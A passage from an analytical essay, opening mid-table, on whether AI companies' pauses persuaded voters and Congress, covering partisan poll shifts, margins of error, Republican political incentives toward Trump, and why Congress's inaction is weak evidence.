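| +5 points | +5 points | +5 points | 15 points (unchanged) |
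| +5 points | 0 | +2.5 points | 20 points (5 wider) |
| +5 points | −2 points | +1.5 points | 22 points (7 wider) |

The top row shows parallel updating. In the middle row, the pause persuades only Democrats, and in the bottom row it causes a small backlash among Republicans. Overall concern rises in all three, so a company that looked only at the national total could count each as a success. The gap could also narrow. If Republicans had moved 5 points and Democrats none, it would have shrunk from 15 points to 10.

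These cases would be hard to tell apart with ordinary polls. If two separate polls each survey 1,000 people, half from each party, the margin of error is about 4.4 points for the change in the average and 8.8 points for the change in the gap. Only the 5-point rise in the average in the top row exceeds its margin, and it barely does. In the bottom row, Republicans have moved away from the warning and the gap has grown by almost half, yet a pollster could truthfully report no significant change in any of these measures. Reducing the margin for the change in the gap to 3.5 points would require more than 6,000 people in each poll.

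### Officials have different reasons to listen

A member of Congress might find a pause convincing and still do nothing about it. Ordinary voters risk almost nothing by changing their minds about AI, but a Republican politician who publicly agrees with the companies is contradicting Trump. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president. Only 40% approved of his handling of AI, but most of the others weren't sure, and just 18% disapproved. A primary challenger could more easily use Trump's 77% approval against the politician than the politician could use the 18% disapproval as a defense.

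The reward for taking that risk would be small. Registered voters ranked AI last among 13 issues in the survey Gold describes, which was commissioned by a group that wants to make AI a bigger issue. Republicans in Congress already know of cases like that of Bob Inglis, who lost his seat after breaking with his party over climate change.

This may be why House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House instead of attacking or supporting the companies. His caution doesn't show what he thinks about the danger. Democrats had the opposite incentive because they could demand action from a Republican president weeks before an election. Their enthusiasm therefore isn't good evidence that the pauses had persuaded them.

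Congress's failure to pass a law in those weeks is also weak evidence that it was unpersuaded. Congress rarely passes major laws that quickly, and a child-safety bill with support from both parties had already stalled several times. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, pointed out that it hadn't even passed a budget. If the chance of no law was 99% with an unpersuaded Congress and 95% with a persuaded one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.04.

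The administration had shown that it could act quickly when it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks in June 2026. It feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. So its officials were willing to treat an AI model as dangerous, at least when the danger was a cyberattack and the government was deciding how to respond.

The most informative response from Congress would have come from a Republican who had opposed regulating AI, changed position after a pause and accepted a fight with Trump over it. Taking that political risk would itself be evidence of sincerity. Hawley doesn't qualify, because he had already proposed government testing of advanced AI in 2025.
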